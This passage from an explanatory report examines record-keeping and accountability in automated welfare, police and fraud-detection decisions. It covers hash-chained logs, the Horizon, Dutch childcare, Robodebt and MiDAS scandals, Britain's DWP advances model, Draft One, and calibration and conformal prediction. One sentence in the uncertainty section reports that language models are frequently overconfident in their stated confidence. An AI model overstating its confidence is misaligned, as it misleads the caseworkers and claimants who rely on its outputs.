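| Decision | 10:10, refused |
| Workload | 40 claims assigned that day; the regional manager approved the number |

The caseworker meant to pay the claim, saw the flag and changed her mind within four minutes, without opening the medical report. The income data behind the flag was 115 days old. She spent ten minutes on the claim, and 40 claims in a six-hour day leave only nine minutes for each, so her workload may explain what looks like automation bias. An appeals officer would also want to question the regional manager, and the data manager who had dismissed the same warning more than three weeks earlier.

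Without the workload and the data manager's entry, the same record would make the caseworker look careless. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place. The risk is greatest for front-line staff, because they work inside the software, while a manager can set a quota outside it, by email. The ministry therefore has to copy managers' choices into the record. Someone also has to link each warning to the case it concerns. Nobody had done this with an analyst's note before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

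The two judgments are the most useful fields for finding out whether the flag changed the caseworker's mind. They work only because she also receives unflagged claims. If every claim had a flag, she would know the tool's output before entering her first judgment. The reading times are less reliable, because she might have left a file open during a phone call or remembered the medical report from an earlier claim. The times give an appeals officer a reason to ask what happened, but they don't prove she was careless.

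The ministry should save the income data as it stood on 9 March, because the register's staff may later correct the entry without leaving a record of what the model used. It should also save the model's exact output. An auditor can reproduce a simple scoring model's result by rerunning it on the saved data, but a language model may give a different answer to the same question.

If an AI agent collects evidence for the caseworker, the log also needs the agent's instructions, each search it ran, what it found and whom it was working for. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which concerns agents that help write software, points out that technical standards define traceability ambitiously. One definition includes how far each part of a product establishes its reason for existing. In practice, organizations approximate traceability with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers,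 which don't show whether the reason was good. Similarly, a complete list of an agent's searches would show the appeals officer that the agent had skipped the medical report, but she would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

### Making changes detectable

If the ministry can quietly edit its log, the log is weak evidence in the ministry's favour. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns a record of any length into a short code. The code for each record also depends on the code before it:

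h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

As a toy example, suppose each record is a number, and H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the records 12, 45 and 30 produce the codes 12, 29 and 33. If someone changes 45 to 46, the codes become 12, 30 and 40, so the final code no longer matches. Anyone could find a different record that produces the same code with this toy function, but doing so is practically impossible with a real one, such as SHA-256.

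The chain alone doesn't stop the ministry from changing a record and recalculating every code after it. The ministry can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside body, such as the national audit office, every evening. An auditor can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the code the outside body received. A SHA-256 code is 32 bytes long and discloses nothing about the claimants.

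This method can't detect a false entry, an edit made before the evening's code goes out, or a decision that nobody logged. An auditor can look for missing records by comparing the log with the refusal letters. The ministry could also lose or withhold the entire log, which can't be recovered from the codes. An outside body should therefore hold an encrypted copy of the records as well as the codes, at least for contested cases.

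Privacy law may eventually require the ministry to delete personal details. To keep the chain intact when that happens, the ministry can store the details separately, so that the chain holds only a hash of the details combined with a random number. After the ministry deletes the details and the random number, an auditor can still check the chain.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when the party under scrutiny controls the records. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran local post offices, mostly because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Staff at Fujitsu, the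 company that built Horizon, could also insert transactions remotely. In the early version, these could look as though the branch had made them, so even a complete list of transactions could have led investigators to blame the wrong person.

The law of evidence made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, found it impractical. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could try to supply that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, sought more of Horizon's data before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft,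 and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021 because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon or disclosed what it knew about the system's problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption had been a blame shield because it let prosecutors rely on Horizon's figures without anyone having to answer for their accuracy.

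The Ministry of Justice took evidence on changing the presumption between January and April 2025. Its consultation covered evidence generated by software, not ordinary digital material such as text messages. Returning to the pre-2000 rule could burden courts with formal certificates for machines that nobody doubts. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more practical rule, under which anyone relying on a computer's output would first have to disclose the computer's known errors and the records of how people managed and changed it. A defendant could then use those records to argue for further disclosure. This seems right because it places the first duty on the party with access to the records.

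### How long to keep logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes many face-recognition searches. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

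The Act does not specify which fields logs must contain for credit and benefits systems. A vendor could probably comply without recording what a caseworker opened or which warnings she dismissed, so a ministry that wants those fields has to ask for them in the contract.

Articles 19 and 26 require vendors and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties will apply to credit and benefits from December 2027. Six months is far too short for a serious dispute. OQ waited more than seven years for the first ruling in her own case against the German regulator. The ministry should keep each record at least until the claimant can no longer appeal, and keep a contested one until the dispute is over.

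### Draft One and California's SB 524

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns the cameras' audio into a draft police report. An officer edits the draft and signs a statement that she has reviewed it. Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge people, although Draft One doesn't recommend a decision itself. If a report contains a false sentence, the officer can blame the software, and the company can blame the officer because she signed the statement.

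In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, kept neither its first draft nor the officer's edits. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that the company designed it this way to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the software had written.

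Even finding the reports could be difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required each report to mention Draft One and could search for the name. When a small Colorado department struggled to answer a similar request, Axon exported the data for it from the company's own record of which reports used the tool.

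Draft One's log entries show who used the tool, but not what the software contributed. One Axon executive answered critics by saying that the tool's safeguards make its use "visible at every stage". That is a fair description of the entries showing who used it, and EFF went too far in claiming there was no meaningful way to audit usage. Another Axon executive argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a draft written in a word processor.

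The second argument is stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports, cites a medical AI system that described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. If an officer missed a mistake like that, a court would need the first draft to know that the software had made it. Axon was also able to store drafts. Axon (2025) described a programme that compared generated drafts with the final reports for agencies that agreed to take part.

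California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, requires police who use AI to write a report to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report. They must also record who used the tool and any footage used to produce the report. The report must name the program and include the officer's signature. Under the law, the draft does not count as the officer's statement. This answers the strongest objection to keeping the draft, that a lawyer could hold an officer to words she never wrote.

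The original bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required the software to save every change and record who made it. The Assembly narrowed those requirements, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), a summary prepared for the final vote. A court can still compare the first draft with the finished report, but if an officer and her supervisor both edited the draft, the court may not be able to tell which of them removed a sentence.

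When the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that departments would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon did change the product, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft, and a report that lists use across a department. The setting is off by default. Departments can also choose to have drafts deleted along with the camera footage, which would break California's rule if they kept the police report longer than the footage.

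Even when the setting is on, Axon doesn't store the extra details an officer speaks or types for the software to include in its draft. It logs only that she added some. If the first draft describes a man reaching for a knife and nothing in the audio supports it, the court still can't tell whether that detail came from the software or the officer. Saving her notes with the draft would solve this.

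### Who reads the record and who answers for it

Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, describes a hiring process that an organization can trace from start to finish but, as in the benefit case, nobody can answer for the result. Heilbrunn argues that the better organizations become at auditing decisions, the harder it gets to find someone responsible. The essay offers no data for this, and it needn't be true. The ministry can link each setting in the log to the owner listed in its pre-launch table, and require that person to reply.

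Little evidence also exists about where logging fails in practice. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation software, notes that earlier research sets out what should be traceable but does not map where traceability fails in a large deployed system. Before launch, the ministry could give an outsider ten finished records and ask her to explain each decision. If she had to ask the staff about something, the records would probably be missing a field for it.

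Adding fields doesn't always improve the log. It already copies medical details that a thief could steal, and it records how long caseworkers spend on each document, which a manager could use to hurry them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything raises privacy and surveillance concerns, and that too much information can be as hard to use as too little. They want records to be relevant to the people likely to ask for them, accurate, proportionate and understandable. By that standard, the ministry could let appeals officers and auditors see the reading times in a disputed case, but forbid managers from using them to rank staff.

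The main drawback is probably the extra staff time. If entering two judgments adds two minutes to a 45-minute review, the ministry's 12 caseworkers will finish about 92 claims a day instead of 96. The drop is small, but some claimants will wait longer, so the ministry might ask for the first judgment on only a random sample of claims. It would still learn how often a flag changes a caseworker's mind.

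None of this helps if outsiders can't demand the record. EFF found that records about Draft One were often difficult or impossible to get, partly because California exempts police reports from public disclosure. A defence lawyer may obtain the first draft in a client's case, but a journalist looking for the same mistake in hundreds of reports probably can't get those drafts. The ministry has more freedom to decide who sees its log. It could enclose the record with each refusal, leaving out only what would help someone commit fraud, so that claimants don't have to know the log exists and ask for it.

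## Welfare fraud detection: risk flags treated as findings

The caseworker in the invented log knew that undeclared income was the main factor behind the flag, but Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims in the 2010s could see only that a claim had a high risk score, not why. Welfare agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan treated grounds for checking a claim as proof that the claimant owed money.

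### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A branch of the Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance for registered childcare in advance and can reclaim it later. About 583,000 households were receiving the allowance when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. From 2013, the branch used a risk-classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, and staff checked high-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these staff were not told why an application had scored highly. They couldn't tell whether to look for a missing invoice or a wrong address, and they couldn't see when a parent's nationality had raised the score.

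One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in this way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority had a reason to check foreign parents' residence status, because they qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but it could have looked that up directly without treating every foreigner as more likely to make a mistake. It also kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities until June 2020, although Computable reports that it should have deleted them in January 2014.

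A check could ruin a family because of how the tax authority interpreted the law. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, so someone who lacked proof of paying €300 might have to repay €10,000. If officials decided that her mistake was deliberate or grossly negligent, they also refused her an affordable repayment plan.

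The model was only part of the scandal. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, doesn't explain why the tax authority pursued Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children. The model can't have selected her, because her bill for more than €100,000 arrived in 2012, the year before the model launched. In 2014 the tax authority stopped paying hundreds of families because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud. A better model might have selected fewer innocent parents, but those it did select would have faced the same rule.

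In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that year. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, continued to accept the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament, which had passed the strict law.

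For years, officials blamed the parents. The responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the next cabinet. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for data processing it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (translation from IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*), but the fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another. Neither the resignations nor the fine required whoever had chosen nationality as an input to explain that choice to the parents.

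By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each receives a flat €30,000, and those who lost more have to make a case for the rest. The government was then aiming to finish the payments by 2027.

The tax authority was also still working out how to check its other selection tools. In August 2025 the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urgently asked it for a plan to test them against Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case. The plan arrived on time that December, according to the regulator's review, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

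### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no machine learning. It used a simple rule that a clerk could apply with a calculator. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply better evidence, the department assumed that she had earned the same amount every fortnight:

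assumed fortnightly earnings = annual earnings ÷ 26

Mia is an invented claimant on a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully declares no earnings, and receives A$6,500. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year.

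Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. At that level, her benefit would have been A$50 (500 − 0.5 × 900). Mia owes nothing, but the department concludes that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with a 10% penalty.

The calculation would have been right if Mia had earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming. But people often move on and off benefits because their work is irregular. The tax office's figure for her annual income was accurate, and the department treated it as equally good evidence of what she had earned in a particular fortnight. This resembles the third condition of agency laundering, which is crediting a process with a reliability it doesn't have.

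Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain them, including discrepancies dating back to 2010–11. Applying the average took the department almost no effort, while disproving the result could require payslips from a business that had since closed. If a recipient never saw the letter, the department could count her silence against her. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began in 2022, rejected the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, it added that a penalty required compelling evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

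The government had legal warnings from the beginning. In November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. The cabinet approved the scheme in 2015. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals later ruled against averaging repeatedly, but the government didn't appeal, so those cases never reached a court that could settle the question for everyone. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised.

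In November 2019, the Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported.

The Royal Commission's 2023 report named several people responsible. It found that Scott Morrison, later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about the plan when he took it there as social services minister. Morrison rejected this. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, did nothing of substance when she learned of information exposing the illegality of averaging. It accused Alan Tudge, a minister responsible for the scheme, of abusing his power by using information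 about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the debts with statistics that the commission said he "knew could not be right". Robert replied that he was the minister who had worked to get the legal advice and close the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post. The newspaper also reported that Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, had testified that Robert initially dismissed her calls to end it.

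A settlement in 2020 was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. Inquiries into individual officials moved more slowly, and took much longer than recipients had been given to account for their earnings. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission. Its inspector criticised that decision because the anti-corruption commissioner knew one of the six and hadn't fully stepped aside. The commission agreed to investigate in February 2025, almost ten years after Robodebt began.

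From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect discrepancies in claims and, in many cases, to decide without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud. Penalties could reach four times the alleged overpayment. An early review of 22,427 automated findings put the error rate at 93%. A fuller state review found that 85% of 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, but a 44% error rate shows that involving them didn't make the findings reliable. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. Claimants also sued contractors in federal court, including FAST Enterprises,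 which had supplied software for the system.

### Britain's "final call"

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defends its fraud model much as the minister did in the benefit case. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. These advances are repayable and support new claimants until their first payment. The model refers the requests it rates riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. A spokesperson said, "Real people always make the final call", according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

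The department has a better case than most for saying this. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), it explains that employees don't see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. They also receive some requests that the model rated low-risk. Both measures should reduce automation bias. When staff approve a referred request, the median delay is one day, which matters to someone with no money but is a much smaller harm than a false debt.

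The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups by how often the model referred people and how often staff then refused their requests. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
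| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as referrals of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals so much more often that they were more than twice as likely to be checked and then cleared. The result was worse for people aged 55 to 65, because the model referred them nearly three times as often and was right much less often when it did. The figure for people over 65 was 49 times, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP acknowledged that the model wasn't working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model.

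These figures are partly circular, because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an employee refuses the request. The employee's decision is therefore both the safeguard against the model's errors and the measure of its accuracy. If staff wrongly refuse people who can't quickly produce the right document, DWP counts those refusals as fraud the model caught. To find out how often this happens, DWP would need a second team to re-examine a sample of refusals without seeing the first decision.

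Trendall reports that staff refused about 7,000 of the requests the model flagged over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, but three times a low rate may still mean that most flagged people are honest. DWP hasn't published the number of referrals, which would settle this. Its transparency record for the Universal Credit Advances Model withholds details including the scale of use and the model's version, which DWP says could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to keep the exact inputs secret, but a much less convincing one for withholding the yearly total of people referred.

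The same record gives no separate way to appeal against the model's part in a refusal, because "There is no automated decision making". An applicant who suspects that software singled her out can only appeal against the employee's decision. Staff don't see the score or know whether the model was involved, which makes their judgment more independent but also means that nobody she deals with can tell her whether it was. DWP could solve this without showing staff the score. The record lists the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the model's senior responsible owner, and that office could tell her after the decision whether the model had referred her request and broadly why.

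DWP has disclosed more since 2025. Earlier analysis became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP published the fairness assessment in July 2025 and the transparency record that December, and in July 2026 it sent the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness. But it has too little data on most protected characteristics to test for bias by race or sex. Amnesty told the committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

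In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the IMA was satisfied, based on classified information from DWP, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That distinguishes the British model from the Dutch one but doesn't explain the figure of 2.27, since a model can disadvantage foreigners through other inputs that are more common among them, such as a recent first claim. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with the department's numbers unless the whole disparity falls on foreigners from outside the EU.

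When an MP asked in October 2026 how many claims AI had referred for investigation, DWP replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This can be literally true, because the model DWP uses flags advances rather than claims, and an employee looks at them first. The reply gave no figures for that model. The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for review, and had again said staff would make all the decisions.

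### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model that avoided these problems and gave up. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance to help decide which needed investigation. According to the City of Amsterdam, it used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city left out nationality and other demographic details, and chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

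In early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city adjusted the training data to correct this and tried the new version on real applications in 2023. MIT Technology Review reported that in this pilot the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals instead. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city had wanted fewer, fairer and better-chosen investigations, so it ended the project that November.

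The changed direction of the bias could partly reflect chance in a short pilot. The measurements also depended on caseworkers, as they did in Britain. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review, explains that the model counted as right to clear someone when caseworkers agreed that no investigation was necessary. The city still had good reason to stop, because it had given the model a fair trial and keeping it would have meant accepting a new bias in return for more investigations. DWP had stronger evidence that its model found fraud, so its choice to retrain and continue isn't plainly wrong, but it has released far less of the data outsiders need to judge that choice.

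When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, caseworkers went back to choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and they have biases too. The city should keep comparing their error rates for different groups, because without that comparison it will know less about how they decide than it learned about the software.

### How to spot a shield in a fraud programme

An auditor can take a sample of refusals and debts, cover up the flag in each file, and check whether the remaining evidence supports the decision. Mia's file would fail because it would contain only an annual income figure and her failure to disprove it, with nothing specific to the fortnights in question, such as her employer's payroll record. If many files fail this test, staff are treating flags as findings, even if the policy says they shouldn't. Reviewers need enough time to look for such evidence, or they will have little to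 add to the flag.

The next thing to check is what happens when a claimant doesn't reply. The agency can reasonably ask her for a document that only she has. But if it could get the same record from an employer or another department, it should do so before declaring a debt, especially one from years ago. If a missing reply automatically creates a debt, the agency can't tell a fraudster from someone who has moved house, and it has no reason to find out.

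The agency's budget may explain why it designed the process this way. The Dutch government expected its extra fraud checks to pay for themselves. Australia announced Robodebt as a budget measure worth more than A$1 billion before the department had raised most of the debts. Britain has committed to saving £14.6 billion by tackling fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. Governments are entitled to plan for savings, and much of this money may be owed, but a manager who withdraws a false debt may then appear to be missing a target.

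An agency can reduce that pressure by subtracting the value of every overturned refusal and debt, and the cost of correcting it, from its reported savings. It should also report how many people it investigated and cleared. Under those rules, Robodebt's managers would have had to report a loss each time the tribunal ruled against averaging, and a minister who read the accounts would have had trouble claiming he had not been told about those losses.

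## Showing uncertainty so that a score cannot pass for a fact

The chance that a flagged claimant has committed fraud depends on how common fraud is, how much of it the tool catches, and how often it flags honest people.

Suppose that 2% of the ministry's claimants commit fraud, and that its tool flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 claimants, 200 commit fraud and the tool flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 honest claimants. The chance that a flagged person has committed fraud is therefore

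(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 / 0.114, or about 14%.

Such a tool can still be useful. If a proper check takes 45 minutes and always uncovers fraud, caseworkers need about five hours to find each fraud among flagged claims, compared with 37.5 hours if they pick claims at random. But if they refused every flagged claim, they would turn away about six honest people for each fraudster.

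A caseworker whose screen shows only "HIGH RISK" can't work any of this out. The label is accurate in that 14% is seven times the average, but she could easily read it as "probably guilty". If the screen shows "about 14 in 100 people flagged like this had committed fraud", she can see that she needs more evidence before refusing. The share of wrong flags, 86%, is also above the 75% threshold in the earlier example of lopsided blame, so even a self-protective caseworker has reason to override the flag.

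The 14% applies only where about 2% of claimants commit fraud. If the vendor tests the same tool on a sample in which half the claims are fraudulent, 89% of the flags will be right, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that number. The ministry has to calculate its own figure, and it also has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to learn how much fraud the tool misses.

### Checking the stated probability

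Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens. To check it, an auditor groups past cases by the probability the tool gave them and counts the outcomes. In this invented table, the tool gives each of the 1,140 flagged claims its own probability:

| Stated probability of fraud | Flagged claims | Confirmed frauds | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
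| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 57 | 57% |

The tool is well calibrated except at its highest scores, where a caseworker is most likely to refuse a claim without looking further. It shows 80% for these claims, but the actual rate was 57%. With 100 claims, chance could plausibly move that rate by about ten points either way, much less than the 23-point gap. The ministry could show 57% instead, then check the new number on later cases.

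Investigators should decide whether each case is fraud without seeing its score, to avoid the circularity in DWP's figures. The auditor should also repeat the table for different groups, because a tool can overstate the risk for older claimants and understate it for younger ones while looking accurate overall. Even a well-calibrated tool may not be useful. If 2% of claimants commit fraud, a tool that gave every claimant a 2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help investigators choose whom to check.

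The same test works when a language model's output includes a confidence level, in words or as a percentage. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how uncertainty is conveyed in such output, describes the models as frequently overconfident, so the test is needed there too.

### Probabilities, intervals and sets

A calibrated probability suits a yes-or-no question with many past cases whose outcomes are known. When there are few such cases, the screen should also show an interval. If a pilot found seven frauds among 50 flagged claims, the rate would be 14%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. With 160 frauds among 1,140 claims, the rate would still be about 14%, but the range would narrow to between 12% and 16%.

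Intervals also suit amounts of money. In the Robodebt example, averaging gave Mia a debt of A$5,850 before the penalty. From her annual earnings alone, the department could have concluded only that she owed between nothing and the full A$6,500 she had received. An official who saw that range would have struggled to justify billing her for an exact sum without first asking when she earned the money.

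For a question with several possible answers, the tool can list the plausible ones. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a tool suggests why a claimant's stated income doesn't match the register, and the ministry wants at least 90% of its lists to include the true cause. The developer takes 99 past mismatches with known causes and, for each, subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave to the true cause, so a higher result means a worse prediction. The developer then takes the 90th smallest result, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

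If that result is 0.85, the tool will list every cause to which the model gives a probability above 15%. For a new claim, the model might give 50% to a late payslip, 30% to an employer's mistake, 18% to an undeclared job and 2% to anything else. The caseworker would see the first three. If the model gave 95% to the late payslip, she would see only that, because the list is shorter when the model has less doubt.

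The 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate can be lower for a particular group, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that a set doesn't show which of its answers are more credible. The method is also a poor fit for the basic fraud question, because when 98% of claimants are honest, a tool that always answered "honest" would meet a 90% guarantee without catching anyone.

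People seem to make better decisions with these lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people on three tasks, such as recognising objects photographed from odd angles. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's three likeliest answers, and some saw a conformal set with about the same chance of including the right one. On every task, participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those shown three answers. When the task was to label the emotion in a Reddit comment, they scored 59.1%, against 55.4%. The model's own first choice was right more often, 67.2% of the time, but participants couldn't simply take it because the sets didn't show which answer the model ranked first.

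The benefit can also differ between groups. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 600 people on similar tasks, including guessing occupations from photographs. Some participants saw lists adjusted to include the right answer equally often for every age group. These lists raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for pictures of younger people and lowered them by 9% for pictures of older people, although the second figure could be due to chance. Older people were harder for the model to classify, so their lists had to be longer to include the right answer as often, and longer lists help less. A ministry using this method should therefore compare the length of the lists across groups as well as how often they include the right answer.

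### When the model may not apply

A probability of 14% expresses uncertainty about the person. Some people flagged like her committed fraud and most did not, and a payslip may show which group she is in. There may also be doubt about whether the model applies to her, perhaps because the sick-pay rules have just changed, or because she works through an app and the past claims include almost nobody like her. The tool may still give her a score near 0% or 100%, and a payslip will not show whether that score is reliable.

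The screen should show these doubts separately, because different people have to resolve them. The caseworker can ask for the payslip, but the official who is responsible for the prediction target has to decide whether the tool should score app workers. Neither could tell from a single line reading "confidence: medium" which doubt they need to resolve.

Old or unreliable data needs its own notice. In the invented log, the caseworker dismissed a warning that the income data was over 90 days old. She might have taken it more seriously if it had included the consequence, for example that the claim would fall below the threshold without that entry. The developer can check this by rerunning the model without the entry.

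If the tool finds too few similar past cases, or key data is missing, it should pass the claim on without a score. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested what people should see when a model defers to them on an image. Telling them that the model had deferred helped, but also showing them its uncertain prediction could harm their decisions, especially when the prediction was wrong. Hiding the score is therefore a sensible starting point, though the ministry should test this on its own staff because the researchers doubted that the exact result would hold for other data and users. The ministry should also send these claims to the ordinary queue, since staff might otherwise read "unable to score" as a reason for suspicion.

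### What people do with displayed uncertainty

An early experiment found that a good display can change how people rely on a tool without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Some participants were told that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. The researchers had checked that these numbers were well calibrated. Participants who saw them switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high, but their final accuracy did not improve, probably because the cases the model found hard were also hard for them.

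This suggests that a caseworker needs something the model lacks, such as the medical report or a phone call to an employer. Knowing that a flag is doubtful doesn't help her much if she has no better way to decide.

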